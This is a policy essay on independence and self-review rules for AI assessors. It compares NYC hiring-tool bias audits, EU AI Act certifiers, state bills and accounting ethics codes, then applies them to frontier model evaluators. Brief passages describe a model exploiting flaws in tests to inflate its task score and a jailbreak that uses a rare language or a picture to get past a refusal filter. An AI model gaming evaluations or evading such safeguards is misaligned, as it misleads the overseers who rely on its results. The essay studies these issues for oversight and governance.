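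The profession is also reconsidering its own rules. In August, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, whose old rules the PCAOB inherited, was weighing how private equity and technology affect independence (Cohn, 2026, *AICPA weighs PE and tech impact on audit independence*). Christina Ho, the former PCAOB member, thought it should be hearing more from technology companies.

Hohl had said in May that the PCAOB would probably do something about its independence rules later in the year. The first rule change the board sent to the SEC in 2026 dealt with quality control instead. The SEC approved those amendments on 2 November, according to its *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Rulemaking* page. On 3 December, Hohl published a statement on AI in financial reporting, subtitled "The Guiding Principles Still Hold", according to Newsroom America's *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt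 Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). No proposal is due before 2027, and the SEC's own bans remain in force.

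## Rules that already bar AI assessors from judging their own work

Several existing laws are meant to separate those who build an AI system from those who assess it. Some are stricter in one respect than the ban on auditors reviewing their own work, and much looser in another. New York City's rule on hiring software comes closest to an outright ban on self-review.

### Hiring software in New York City

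Under New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, an employer may use software to score or sort job applicants only after a "bias audit", which the law defines as an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor. The audit is valid for one year, and the employer must publish a summary of it.

The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 40 divided by 50, or 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require the employer to act on a bad result, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

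The city's first draft said that an auditor must not be "involved in using or developing" the tool, according to JD Supra. The final version, in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), is wider. It excludes anyone who:

- is or was involved in using, developing or distributing the tool;
- has an employment relationship with the vendor, or with an employer that wants to use the tool, at any point during the audit; or
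- has a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in either of them at any point during the audit.

Only the first of these is about self-review, and it has no time limit, so a programmer who worked on a tool in 2020 can never audit it. The department's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that past involvement disqualifies people "regardless of where they work currently". American law is less strict with financial auditors, who may sometimes take on a client after doing work that another firm has since audited.

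The other two bars apply only during the audit. Someone who leaves the vendor on a Friday could start auditing its tool the following Monday, provided they never worked on that tool and have no remaining financial interest in the company.

The rule doesn't say what "involved" means. Suppose an auditor finds a ratio of 0.7, traces it to one question in an online test and tells the vendor, which deletes the question. A year later, the same auditor measures a tool that was changed on its advice. The international code for accountants has an express exception for advice that comes out of an audit, but the city hasn't said whether such advice counts as involvement. It is also unclear whether an auditing firm that hires the tool's programmer loses its independence or only has to keep the programmer off the audit, since the rule refers to "a person or group".

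A firm that built a vendor's other products can audit this tool, because the rule covers only involvement in the tool being audited. The definition also does not mention fees. A vendor may commission the audit of its own tool, and the auditor could presumably sell the vendor unrelated consulting too, unless the city counts the fee as a financial interest.

### Compliance in New York

Few audits have appeared. For *Null Compliance* (2024), student researchers looked for audits on the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. Of these employers, 267 had open jobs covered by the law, and the researchers found audit reports from 14, according to Consumer Reports' *NYC Algorithmic Transparency Law is Falling Short of Its Goals*. The other 253 weren't necessarily breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether a tool influences their decisions enough for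 the law to apply. An outsider therefore can't tell an employer that is ignoring the law from one that has no tool covered by it.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer search that took hundreds of hours and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only 11 auditors produced these reports, and three of them produced more than half. The researchers couldn't find the auditor's name for about four of the audits, so readers can't check whether those auditors were independent.

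Bias auditors have no equivalent of the PCAOB. New York City doesn't require auditors to get approval and keeps no list of approved ones. The department relies mainly on complaints. But when the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, tested the city's telephone hotline, 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

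The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits. Some concerned the auditor's independence, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt. Timko and Schmidt both work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues found.

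The department agreed to adopt 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to review audits more thoroughly and get technical help from the city's technology office. But it refused to look for violations that no one had complained about, or to fully investigate the ones the comptroller had found. A job applicant is unlikely to know that the auditor once helped write the software, so complaints are a poor way to enforce this part of the law.

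### The EU's certifiers

The EU's AI Act sets stricter rules for systems it classes as "high-risk", such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. Before selling one, the provider (usually the company that developed it) must show that the system meets the Act's requirements. In some cases an outside organisation has to check this. These organisations are called notified bodies, because a national authority approves them and notifies the European Commission.

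Article 31, as published on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, sets the conditions for approval. It bars a notified body, its top managers and its assessors from being directly involved in the "design, development, marketing or use" of high-risk AI systems. It also bars them from doing anything else that could conflict with their independent judgment, "in particular" consultancy.

Article 31's ban is wider than the ban on auditors. Deloitte may audit one bank and install software at another, but Article 31 refers to high-risk systems in general, not only to the one under assessment. An organisation that designs hiring software apparently can't certify another company's face-recognition system. The assessing body must also be independent of the provider's competitors, who might want the provider's product to fail. Accounting rules have no close equivalent, perhaps because few people worry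 that an auditor will be too hard on a client.

A certifier may still use a system that it needs for its own operations. Without this exception, it could lose its status by buying security software it had approved.

Article 31 is less precise about the past, because it is written in the present tense and has no look-back period. An engineer who left a provider last month could perhaps assess that provider's system this month. The body's general duty to safeguard impartiality ought to prevent this, but the body itself has to write and apply the procedures. A large accounting firm might also try to put its certification work into a separate company. The ban names the body, its managers and its assessors, but not sister companies, whereas the accountants' definition of self-review covers a firm's whole network. National authorities would have to decide whether such a company was really independent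 of a consultancy with the same owner.

### Providers that assess themselves

Most providers of high-risk systems will never need a notified body. Under Article 43, the providers of most stand-alone systems check their own quality controls and technical documents against the Act, then declare that the system complies. According to a guide by Standard Intelligence, a vendor, they may still hire one, for example because a customer insists.

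The main exception among stand-alone systems is biometrics, such as software that identifies people by their faces. Even there, the provider may assess itself if it has fully applied EU-recognised technical standards. AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, goes through the procedures in those laws, which often involve an outside body.

So the Act has a strict rule about who may assess high-risk systems, but most providers don't have to use an assessor it covers. The maker of a hiring tool can approve it for sale in Paris, but an outsider must audit it before an employer can use it in New York. This comparison is slightly unfair to the EU, because the New York audit covers only differences between groups, while the European assessment also covers risk management, data quality, human oversight and security. EU regulators can demand the assessment documents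 afterwards, but until they do, only the company selling the system has judged it.

It will be some time before anyone knows how well the independence rule works, because the duties for high-risk systems have been delayed. Notified bodies have had to meet the conditions in Article 31 since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 31*. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to follow a year later. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them until 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The date for systems embedded in products is now 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association.

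### The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and doesn't require outside audits of them. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can follow to show they are meeting their legal duties. According to *AI Audits*, a policy memo written that autumn, its signatories by September included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security.

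Developers that sign the safety chapter write a "Model Report" for each of their most capable models. They have to include any results from independent external evaluators and security reviewers, or explain why there are none. Under the Code, evaluators should be qualified, get adequate access and resources, and work without interference. These conditions protect evaluators from the developer, but they don't cover an evaluator who helped design the developer's safety tests and later has to assess them.

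A developer may go without external evaluators if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the full process. It may also go without them if it searched early enough and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

The second exemption deals with a shortage of evaluators, like the shortage of auditors that large companies complain about. It lets an AI developer that can't find an evaluator skip the evaluation, whereas a listed company must be audited even if all four big firms have conflicts. This at least avoids passing off a conflicted evaluator as an independent one, but the developer both runs the search and judges whether it has failed. It might be better to use the conflicted evaluator and publish the conflict, since a biased test by people who know the model may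 still find problems.

### American states

California and New York both considered mandatory audits of the companies that develop the most capable models, and both dropped them. Early drafts of California's SB 53 would have required annual independent audits from 2030 and set qualifications for the auditors. An amendment removed these provisions in September 2025, shortly before the bill became law. Developers must still publish how much third-party evaluators were involved in their assessments of catastrophic risk, but they don't have to use any.

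New York also dropped an audit requirement from its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. One draft called for an annual third-party audit and a certificate signed by the lead auditor. The next draft removed the audit, and the version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 did not restore it. *AI Audits* attributes such removals to a wish to get bills passed more smoothly. In both states, a developer therefore describes its own precautions, and the state can act if the description is false.

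Two other bills from 2025, Illinois's HB 3506 and Michigan's HB 4668, kept the audit. They would require a large developer to hire a third-party auditor at least once a year to check whether the developer had followed its own safety protocol, its written plan for managing severe risks. The developer would have to give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit and publish the report within 90 days. The state attorney general could see an unredacted copy and seek penalties of up to $1 million.

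According to *AI Audits*, the Illinois bill requires the auditor to be "reputable", and the Michigan bill requires expertise in both corporate compliance and AI model safety. Neither condition has much to do with self-review. The term "third-party" excludes the developer's own staff, but it does not clearly exclude a consultancy that the developer hired to write the protocol.

That would matter because the auditor also has to point out passages too vague for anyone to tell whether the developer complied. Suppose a consultancy writes that the developer will test each model "thoroughly" before release, and then returns as auditor. It should report that "thoroughly" is too vague to check. But the consultancy chose the word, may think its meaning is obvious, and was paid by the client to write it. One sentence barring auditors that helped write or carry out the protocol would solve the problem.

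Virginia is at an earlier stage. In April 2026 it told a legislative commission to study whether "independent verification organizations" could assess AI models, and to report by 1 November. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, lists some of what the commission had to consider, including ways to measure risk and the practices of other states. Brown's list doesn't include whether a verifier may also advise the company it verifies.

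### What accounting firms already owe

An accounting firm that gives assurance on an AI system must already follow independence rules, even where no AI law applies. Part 4A of the international ethics code covers audits of accounts, and Part 4B covers assurance on most other things, such as a company's carbon emissions or the behaviour of its software.

Firms usually do this work under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on matters other than historical accounts. Brown, whose firm BABL AI sells audits of AI systems, explains that the standard requires an independent practitioner, suitable criteria and enough evidence to support a conclusion. The practitioner can give "reasonable" assurance, which is a positive opinion, or "limited" assurance, which only reports whether the practitioner found anything to suggest that the claim is materially wrong.

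Part 4B distinguishes the thing being examined, the "underlying subject matter", from a claim about it, the "subject matter information". For example, a hiring tool is the underlying subject matter, and the employer's statement that the tool selects women at no less than four-fifths of the rate for men is the subject matter information. An engagement in which the firm reports on such a claim made by another party is called an attestation engagement.

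According to IESBA's 2021 text, a self-review threat might arise if the firm helps prepare the claim and then gives assurance on it. Its examples are a forecast and a valuation. If the firm works on the tool itself, it must apply the code's general method and consider how much its work affects the tool and how far the assurance will rely on that work. It may not take on management's responsibility for the tool or the claim.

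The absolute ban on self-review for public interest entities has no equivalent here. If the client is a listed company or a bank and the results will be public, the firm must consider that people expect more independence, but it may still use safeguards, such as a separate team. If the results go to a regulator, the relevant IESBA paragraph "encourages" the firm, but does not require it, to tell the regulator about any self-review threat and what the firm did about it.

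Part 4B also applies only when an accountant is giving assurance. It doesn't cover the same tests if the firm sells them as advice, with no conclusion for outsiders to rely on. Most work by specialist AI testing companies falls outside Part 4B too, though a law, a contract or a standard such as ISAE 3000 can impose similar rules.

### A firm that built the system

Suppose an accounting firm's consultants build a tool that screens applicants for a bank with offices in New York and Paris. The firm doesn't audit the bank's accounts. In the first year, the tool selects 400 of 1,000 men and 340 of 1,000 women. The women's impact ratio is 34% divided by 40%, or 0.85. The bank wants to announce that its tool passes the four-fifths rule and asks the firm's assurance arm to confirm that it does.

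The division is easy to check, but another 200 applicants did not give their sex. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much such gaps could change the ratio by assuming that all the missing people belonged to one group. If all 200 were women and the tool rejected every one, it selected 340 of 1,200 women, or 28%, and the ratio is 0.71. If it selected them all, the ratio is 1.13. In the published New York audits that gave enough information, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 on this method. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the others, that share was 28%.

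The assurance team therefore has to judge whether the bank can fairly claim a pass. The team's colleagues designed the application form and made the question about sex optional. They may have thought carefully and decided that the gap in the data would be harmless. If the team disagrees, it has to tell the bank that the system it bought from the firm can't support the announcement.

In New York, the firm can't do the bias audit because it was involved in developing the tool. Using a separate team or waiting several years wouldn't change this. If the consultants replaced most of the software five years later, somebody would have to decide whether it was still the same tool.

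In Paris, the hiring tool would be high-risk, but the provider, whether that is the bank or the firm, could do its own assessment once the duties take effect, so Article 31 would not apply.

Under Part 4B, the firm might be able to give the bank its assurance report, but only if it could show that the bank's managers had made the important decisions about the tool and that a separate team or an outside reviewer had reduced the threat to an acceptable level. The bank must appoint someone with suitable skill to oversee the work, but that person doesn't have to be able to redo it. PwC's client also approved settings that it lacked the expertise to choose. If the consultants had also calculated the 0.85 for the bank, the firm would be checking its own claim about its own tool, and a reasonable outsider would be unlikely to accept that.

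Under the international code, the answer would probably not change much if the firm also audited the bank's accounts. The code's two-part test for audits depends on whether the work affects the accounts, and a tool that screens applicants hardly does. The same consultants could not build the bank's credit-loss model, which does affect them. The code is therefore strictest about errors that would mislead investors, and it leaves more to the firm's judgment when an error would deny people jobs.

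### Assurance on algorithms as a business

Large accounting firms already sell assurance on algorithms, most visibly under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms and search engines to have an independent audit every year. The audits cover recommendation and content moderation systems, among other things. According to Brown, the Commission modelled the audit method on ISAE 3000 and requires reasonable assurance, and the Big Four took part in the early audits.

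The Act's independence rule is much like the one for financial auditors. Under Article 37, an auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the matters under audit in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to sell any for 12 months afterwards. It may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, or accept a fee that depends on the result. The limit on earlier services is easy to check, but a firm that helped to design a recommendation system could audit it 13 months later, when much of the firm's work might still be in use. New York's permanent bar would prevent this.

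Fees create a separate problem, a self-interest threat. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) raises the question of whether PwC or EY would hesitate to publish a negative report on Meta's or Google's recommendation system if the same firm also audited the company's accounts. The 12-month rule doesn't remove this threat, because it doesn't restrict auditing the accounts.

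Brown says the Big Four handled questions of procedure well, such as whether a platform had a process for managing risk and followed it. They had difficulty judging how the algorithms behaved, because there were hardly any agreed criteria and each firm had to develop its own. This allows a kind of self-review that the rules don't obviously cover. If a firm's consultants teach clients to meet the firm's private criteria, its auditors will probably find that those clients do well, even if the firm has never worked on their software.

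Brown argues that the field should stop reinventing independence rules, which accountants have had for decades, and work on the criteria instead. He is right that criteria are scarcer, though his own firm would gain from wider use of the accountants' framework. But the independence rules that come with ISAE 3000 are in Part 4B, which allows safeguards in cases where the rules for auditing a listed company's accounts require the firm to refuse. A legislature that adopts "the accountants' rules" for AI without specifying which part will probably get the weaker rules.

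| Rule | Whom it bars | What counts as involvement | How far back | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US audit ban | The whole audit firm | Nine categories of service | The period of the accounts and the time as auditor | Audit committee, PCAOB, SEC |
| New York City, hiring tools | A "person or group" | Using, developing or distributing the tool | No limit | City agency, mostly after complaints |
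| EU AI Act, Article 31 | Notified body, its top managers and assessors | Designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI; consultancy | No set period | National authorities |
| EU AI Act, self-assessment | Nobody | Not applicable | Not applicable | Regulators, afterwards |
| EU Digital Services Act | The auditing organisation | Other services related to the matters under audit | 12 months, and 12 months afterwards | European Commission |
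| Illinois and Michigan bills | The developer itself | Not being a third party | No set period | State attorney general |
| International code, Part 4B | The accounting firm, if safeguards are not enough | Preparing the claim or affecting the system | Depends on the threat | The firm first, then its professional regulator |

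## Applying the auditors' test to outside assessors of frontier AI

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, often ask outsiders to assess a model before its release. Much of this work goes to small specialist organisations, such as the non-profits METR and Apollo Research, and to government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. These assessors have no independence rules comparable to those for auditors. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, which draws on interviews with assessors, reports that many have commercial relationships with companies they might evaluate, and that the field has no shared definition of a conflict of interest. The accountants' two-part test for self-review could form part of such a definition.

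### Translating the test

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggest AI equivalents for the things an auditor examines. They compare financial statements to system cards, the documents in which a developer describes a new model's abilities and risks, and internal controls to the developer's safety and security measures. With these substitutions, an assessor faces a self-review threat if there is a risk that:

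- (a) its earlier work forms part of or affects the model, its safeguards or the developer's claims about its safety; and
- (b) during the assessment, it will evaluate or rely on judgments it made, or activities it performed, in that earlier work.

As in accounting, "its" would cover the whole organisation and its affiliates. Both conditions matter. An assessor that wrote a developer's filter for hacking requests has affected the safeguards, but it could still test whether the model invents medical facts. It could not test the filter or rely on it when judging whether the model is safe overall.

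### Frameworks, tests and repairs

By May 2025, at least 12 developers had published safety frameworks setting out how they would manage severe risks from their models. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of review. An adequacy review examines whether the framework is good enough, and a compliance review examines whether the developer has followed it. An evaluator that helped write the framework clearly should not judge its adequacy, but it might seem a reasonable choice for a compliance review, which takes the framework as given.

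Suppose the framework requires extra protections once a model can complete 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and the new model completes 46%. The reviewer has to decide whether the developer tested the model hard enough for that score to be reliable. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that in one hacking test by the UK's AI Security Institute, performance rose by up to 59% when models could process 100 million tokens (units of text) instead of 10 million. A framework that sets the 50% limit without saying how much text the model may process therefore has a serious gap. A reviewer new to the document would probably report it. The evaluator that drafted the limit may have thought the point too obvious to mention, or may not want to admit leaving it out, so it fails the auditors' test for a compliance review too.

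The problem is different when a developer has trained its model on an evaluator's tests. Say the evaluator has 200 requests for help with building weapons, and the model answers 60 of them. The developer trains it on those requests until it refuses them all, but it would still answer 40 out of 200 new ones. If the evaluator reuses its old requests, it will report that the failure rate has fallen from 30% to zero, when the true rate is 20%.

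This case meets both conditions, because the tests shaped the model and the evaluator is relying on them. But the evaluator may be objective, and a different assessor using the same tests would get the same wrong answer, so the tests need to be replaced. If the evaluator had sold its tests to the developer as training material, there would also be an ordinary self-review threat, because bad results would reflect badly on its product.

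*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, suggests keeping test questions or answers private to reduce this risk. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to train on an evaluator's material, though they report that companies often refuse. They also suggest that evaluators hide marked text in their tests to detect later whether a model has learned from those tests.

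OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath raised a similar worry. The research group Epoch AI built this set of difficult mathematics problems with OpenAI's money, and OpenAI got access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch disclosed the funding in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced a record score on the problems. Epoch later said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on them and that Epoch was holding some back for its own checks. Epoch had not built the model it was measuring, and designing a test is no more self-review than an auditor's choice of procedures. A rule against self-review would therefore not have addressed the concerns that Epoch might be reluctant to upset a funder and that OpenAI had access its competitors lacked.

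An assessor that finds a flaw, advises on the repair and then certifies it is harder to classify. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in a rare language. The assessor advises the developer to translate every request into English before screening it, and the developer does so. Accountants would probably allow this advice, because their code has an exception for matters that arise during an audit, as long as the client makes the decision. Security testing works similarly. Brundage and colleagues note that testers and companies often fix weaknesses together over several rounds.

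The exception suits AI better than it suited PwC's software client in this respect, because a frontier developer has enough expertise to reject advice, while the client could not judge the settings it approved. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its method for estimating the worst that a malicious user could do with the model. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company changed the method on their advice and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

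Certifying the repair is more of a problem. The assessor will check that translation stops the attack it found, but it may not think of attacks that translation doesn't stop, such as a request hidden in a picture. Someone who had no part in the advice should therefore attack the repaired model. If the assessor had written the translation software, the exception would not apply.

### Former employees and automated graders

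American rules bar a client's former employees from helping to audit any period in which they worked for the client. Models have no accounting periods, but the same problem can arise when outsiders assess them. Suppose an engineer builds a developer's filter for questions about biological weapons, leaves in March and joins an assessor in April. The assessor is examining a model that the developer released the previous November. If she helps test the filter, she will be reviewing her own work.

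Making her wait a year might not solve this, because the developer may use the same filter in its next three models. But she could reasonably examine a system that another team built after she left, if she has no shares in the company and no strong loyalty to her old colleagues. A rule based on what she worked on would address the self-review threat better than one based only on dates.

Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors. If a long wait would exclude too many experts, they would let recent employees work as subcontractors on a narrow technical question, but not lead the audit. This limits a former employee's influence over the conclusion, but it could make self-review worse, because the engineer is probably best qualified to answer a question about the filter she built. Her contract should exclude that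 question, although she could still explain to the team how the filter works.

Shares are another difficulty, because many frontier developers have been private companies, whose former employees cannot easily sell their shares at short notice. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs.

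Assessors also increasingly use one language model to grade another's answers. If the grader is the model under assessment, or another model trained from the same base, the developer's work is in effect grading itself. A model whose training never covered a certain poison might give instructions for making it and then grade that answer as harmless. The grader has no fee or career to protect, so the failure is more like that of an auditor who misses an error than one who is afraid to report it.

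The International Network advises evaluators to check graders for bias and to compare their grades with human judgments on a representative sample. The sample needs to include answers that the grader didn't flag. Suppose a grader reads 1,000 answers and flags 50 as harmful. People who reread only those 50 can find false alarms, but not harmful answers that the grader missed. If they also read 100 of the other 950, chosen at random, and find four harmful ones, the grader has probably missed about 38. If the 50 flagged answers were all harmful, the model's failure rate is nearer 9% than 5%. A grader from another company is less likely to have the same gaps as the model it grades, but it may have learned from similar data, so it needs checking too.

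### What the proposals would forbid

Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors check developers' safety claims using confidential information, under a supervisory body modelled on the PCAOB. The auditors' pay could not depend on their findings, and they would have to keep "strict boundaries" between assurance and other work such as consulting. The proposal doesn't settle whether a boundary requires a different firm or only a different team.

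Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to avoid depending on a single client. They think AI may need a higher limit than the 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees often set in other fields, because there are so few frontier developers. Several of the authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that assess AI and could gain business if developers adopted the proposal. That work also makes them well placed to describe what goes wrong now.

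Homewood and colleagues count model evaluations, as well as consulting, among the services that could bias a compliance reviewer, and suggest that developers choose a reviewer that sells them neither. The auditors' test, applied to AI, supports this because a safety framework usually commits the developer to evaluating its models properly, so a reviewer that had run those evaluations would be judging its own work.

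But this advice is hard to combine with another of their suggestions. Their middle option, between a minimal and a comprehensive review, pairs a Big Four accounting firm with an AI evaluation firm. The evaluation firms that know a developer's models best are those that have already tested them. To follow the advice, the developer would have to hire an evaluation firm that had not tested its models, or give the accounting firm another expert to help it check the tests.

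The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, has published a report on third-party assessments that takes a more relaxed view. It describes three jobs for an outside assessor:

- **Confirmation.** The assessor repeats the developer's tests or reviews its methods and reasoning.
- **Robustness.** The assessor applies methods of its own.
- **Supplementation.** The assessor designs tests for the developer's internal use, or adds staff during busy periods.

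The Forum wants assessors who repeat a developer's tests to be independent of the development process. But it has no rule against an assessor designing tests for a developer one year and confirming the results the next, which would clearly fail the auditors' test as adapted for AI.

Internal audit could create the same conflict. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, discuss hiring an outside firm to test a developer's controls for its board. They think full outsourcing may raise fewer doubts about independence than an in-house team. That is plausible as long as the firm does nothing else for the developer. If it also did the compliance review for outsiders, it would be in the same position as Andersen at Enron.

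The AI Evaluator Forum, which METR and other assessors founded in December 2025, already has a voluntary standard that requires members to disclose potential conflicts, including financial dependence. Readers would then at least know if an assessor had worked on the safeguards it praised. The Partnership on AI recommends professional associations that investigate complaints against AI assessors and can expel members, which would help enforce such a standard.

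### How AI differs from accounts

An auditor checks accounts against published accounting standards, but AI assessors often have to work out the criteria with the client. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that "a hundred percent of the time" she helps the client define what a good result would be. If helping to define the criteria counted as earlier work, nearly every assessor would fail the auditors' test.

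Designing the test need not count as self-review if the assessor's criteria are kept separate from the developer's promises. One of Chowdhury's clients wanted to know whether an AI system in a car would distract the driver, and no standard test existed. An assessor that decides how to measure distraction is choosing its procedures, as an auditor does. If it also writes the safety claim that the carmaker publishes, it is helping to prepare the statement it will check. Brundage and colleagues recommend that assessors record their questions and pass marks before seeing any results, which would make it harder to adjust these criteria in the client's favour.

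The lack of standards also makes independence more important, because more of the result depends on the assessor's judgment. Brown explains that the general assurance standard ISAE 3000 already distinguishes the party that measures something from the practitioner who gives an opinion on it. Anyone can ask whether the same firm has done both, even if nobody agrees on how to measure safety.

The shortage of skilled people is a more serious objection. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the main organisations together had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety assessment. METR had roughly 21 to 50 employees and Apollo Research 15 to 20. The large accounting firms have plenty of staff, but Homewood and colleagues rate them low on AI expertise and high on experience of compliance reviews, and rate evaluation firms high on AI expertise and low on compliance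 experience. A Big Four firm with no previous work for the developer might therefore be very independent and still miss important errors.

Developers have the skills to assess frontier AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed each other's systems. This avoids self-review, but each company might want its rival to look bad, or might be lenient in the hope of similar treatment. Mixed teams seem better. A lead assessor with no earlier role could take responsibility for the conclusion, and specialists could cover subjects in which they have no work of their own to defend.

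A broader ban would worsen the shortage more. Suppose eight organisations can test for biological risks, and four developers each hire two of them as advisers, with no overlap. If the rule bars an organisation only from assessing safeguards it worked on, each developer can still choose among the other six. If the rule bars any organisation that advises a frontier developer, as the EU's rule for certifiers of high-risk systems roughly does, none of the eight can act as an assessor.

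An assessor that keeps its distance from the developer may also do a poor job. OpenAI's playbook explains that a model's score can depend heavily on the harness, the software that lets the model use tools and keep track of a long task. An outsider with a bad harness may conclude that a dangerous model is harmless. For gpt-oss, OpenAI asked outsiders to review its experiments rather than repeat them, because few organisations outside the major developers had the necessary equipment and skills.

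The test allows an assessor close access to a developer, as long as the assessor did not produce the work under review. Auditors spend weeks in their clients' offices reading confidential records and questioning staff, but they do not keep the clients' books. An AI assessor can likewise study a developer's code and ask its engineers for help. Knowledge from a paid advisory job might also improve the assessment, but the assessor can learn much of it from the developer during the assessment.

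Close contact gives the developer influence over the assessor. OpenAI now supplies evaluators with guidance on getting the best performance from its models, and asks those measuring capabilities to include a baseline test with its own coding tool, Codex. This is sensible, but assessors should report which advice they followed and also try other methods.

Outside assessors also need to be free to reject a result that looks good. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete software tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and excluding these cut the estimate to about six hours. If METR had earlier helped the developer stop such cheating, it would have had a reason to count fewer successes as cheating.

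Models change much faster than accounts. Gomez and colleagues cite a rate of about one major release every 110 days. They expect findings about a model's behaviour to go out of date quickly, and findings about how a company makes decisions to last longer. Brundage and colleagues propose stating the conditions under which a conclusion holds, such as the model version and its safety settings, and withdrawing or downgrading the conclusion if these change.

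All of this makes self-review build up faster, though it doesn't affect who should reach the conclusion. A developer that released a model every 110 days would release about ten in three years. An assessor that recommended a change to the first could end up reviewing the results of its own advice in each of the other nine. Rotation rules would have to account for the number of models an assessor had examined as well as its years of service.

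Continuous monitoring, which Brundage and colleagues favour as a supplement to periodic reviews, has a similar drawback. If an auditor's software monitors a model for changes and the developer comes to rely on it to catch failures, the software becomes one of the developer's safeguards, and the auditor would then be assessing its own product. The SEC made much the same objection to audit firms that did a client's internal audit.

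The developer often chooses and pays the assessor. Listed companies pay their auditors too, but they cannot go without an audit. An AI developer can stop inviting an assessor whose findings it dislikes. OpenAI says it offers to pay all its assessors, although some decline, and that payment never depends on the result. It also reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. An assessor that wants early access to the next model may soften its criticism, even if it takes no money and has never advised the company.

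A ban on self-review can't fix this, so other proposals would change who pays. Brundage and colleagues discuss payment by insurers, by a regulator or through an industry levy, and call for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help start. This would make an assessor less dependent on any one company. But if the Forum also chose the assessors, the developers would still be choosing them collectively.

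### Four designs for a rule

The translated test identifies a threat, but a regulator would still have to decide what follows from it.

| Design | Failure it mainly addresses | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Separate teams with disclosure | People overlook their own mistakes | The organisation still has a client and a reputation to protect |
| Full ban on self-review of frontier models | Assessors overlook their organisation's mistakes or hesitate to report them | Too few eligible assessors |
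| Ban only for the most capable models | The same failures, where they could do the most harm | Dangerous models fall below the threshold |
| Government assessors | Developers choose and pay their own assessors | Too few staff, political pressure, and institutes that test their own advice |

Separate teams for advice and review make sense at an accounting firm with thousands of employees. At an organisation with 20, the people who advised on a safeguard probably work closely with the people who will test it. Barring the advisers from the test would mean barring nearly everyone, because colleagues share the work and the income. Disclosing the earlier advice helps readers decide how far to trust the result, but it doesn't give them a second opinion.

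A full ban is easier to enforce, since nobody has to judge whether two teams are really separate. But it would also apply to modest models from small developers, which might struggle to afford a second assessor. Accountants faced a similar choice and banned self-review only for public interest entities. The equivalent for AI would be a ban for the most capable models, with separate teams and disclosure for the rest.

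Brundage and colleagues already divide developers in this way when they discuss how thorough an audit should be. They define frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. For these systems they recommend a basic level of assurance, about as thorough as the best current practice. For the companies closest to the frontier, they recommend a higher level, with more access to confidential information and less reliance on the company's word. A regulator could apply the ban to audits at the higher level.

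Any threshold will miss some cases. Brundage and colleagues point out that a specialised model might be dangerous in one field but score poorly on general tests. A developer below the threshold may also cross it with its next model, after its assessor has spent two years advising on the safeguards. The assessor would then have to stop advising, and another organisation could redo part of the assessor's work, as when an auditor's private client lists its shares.

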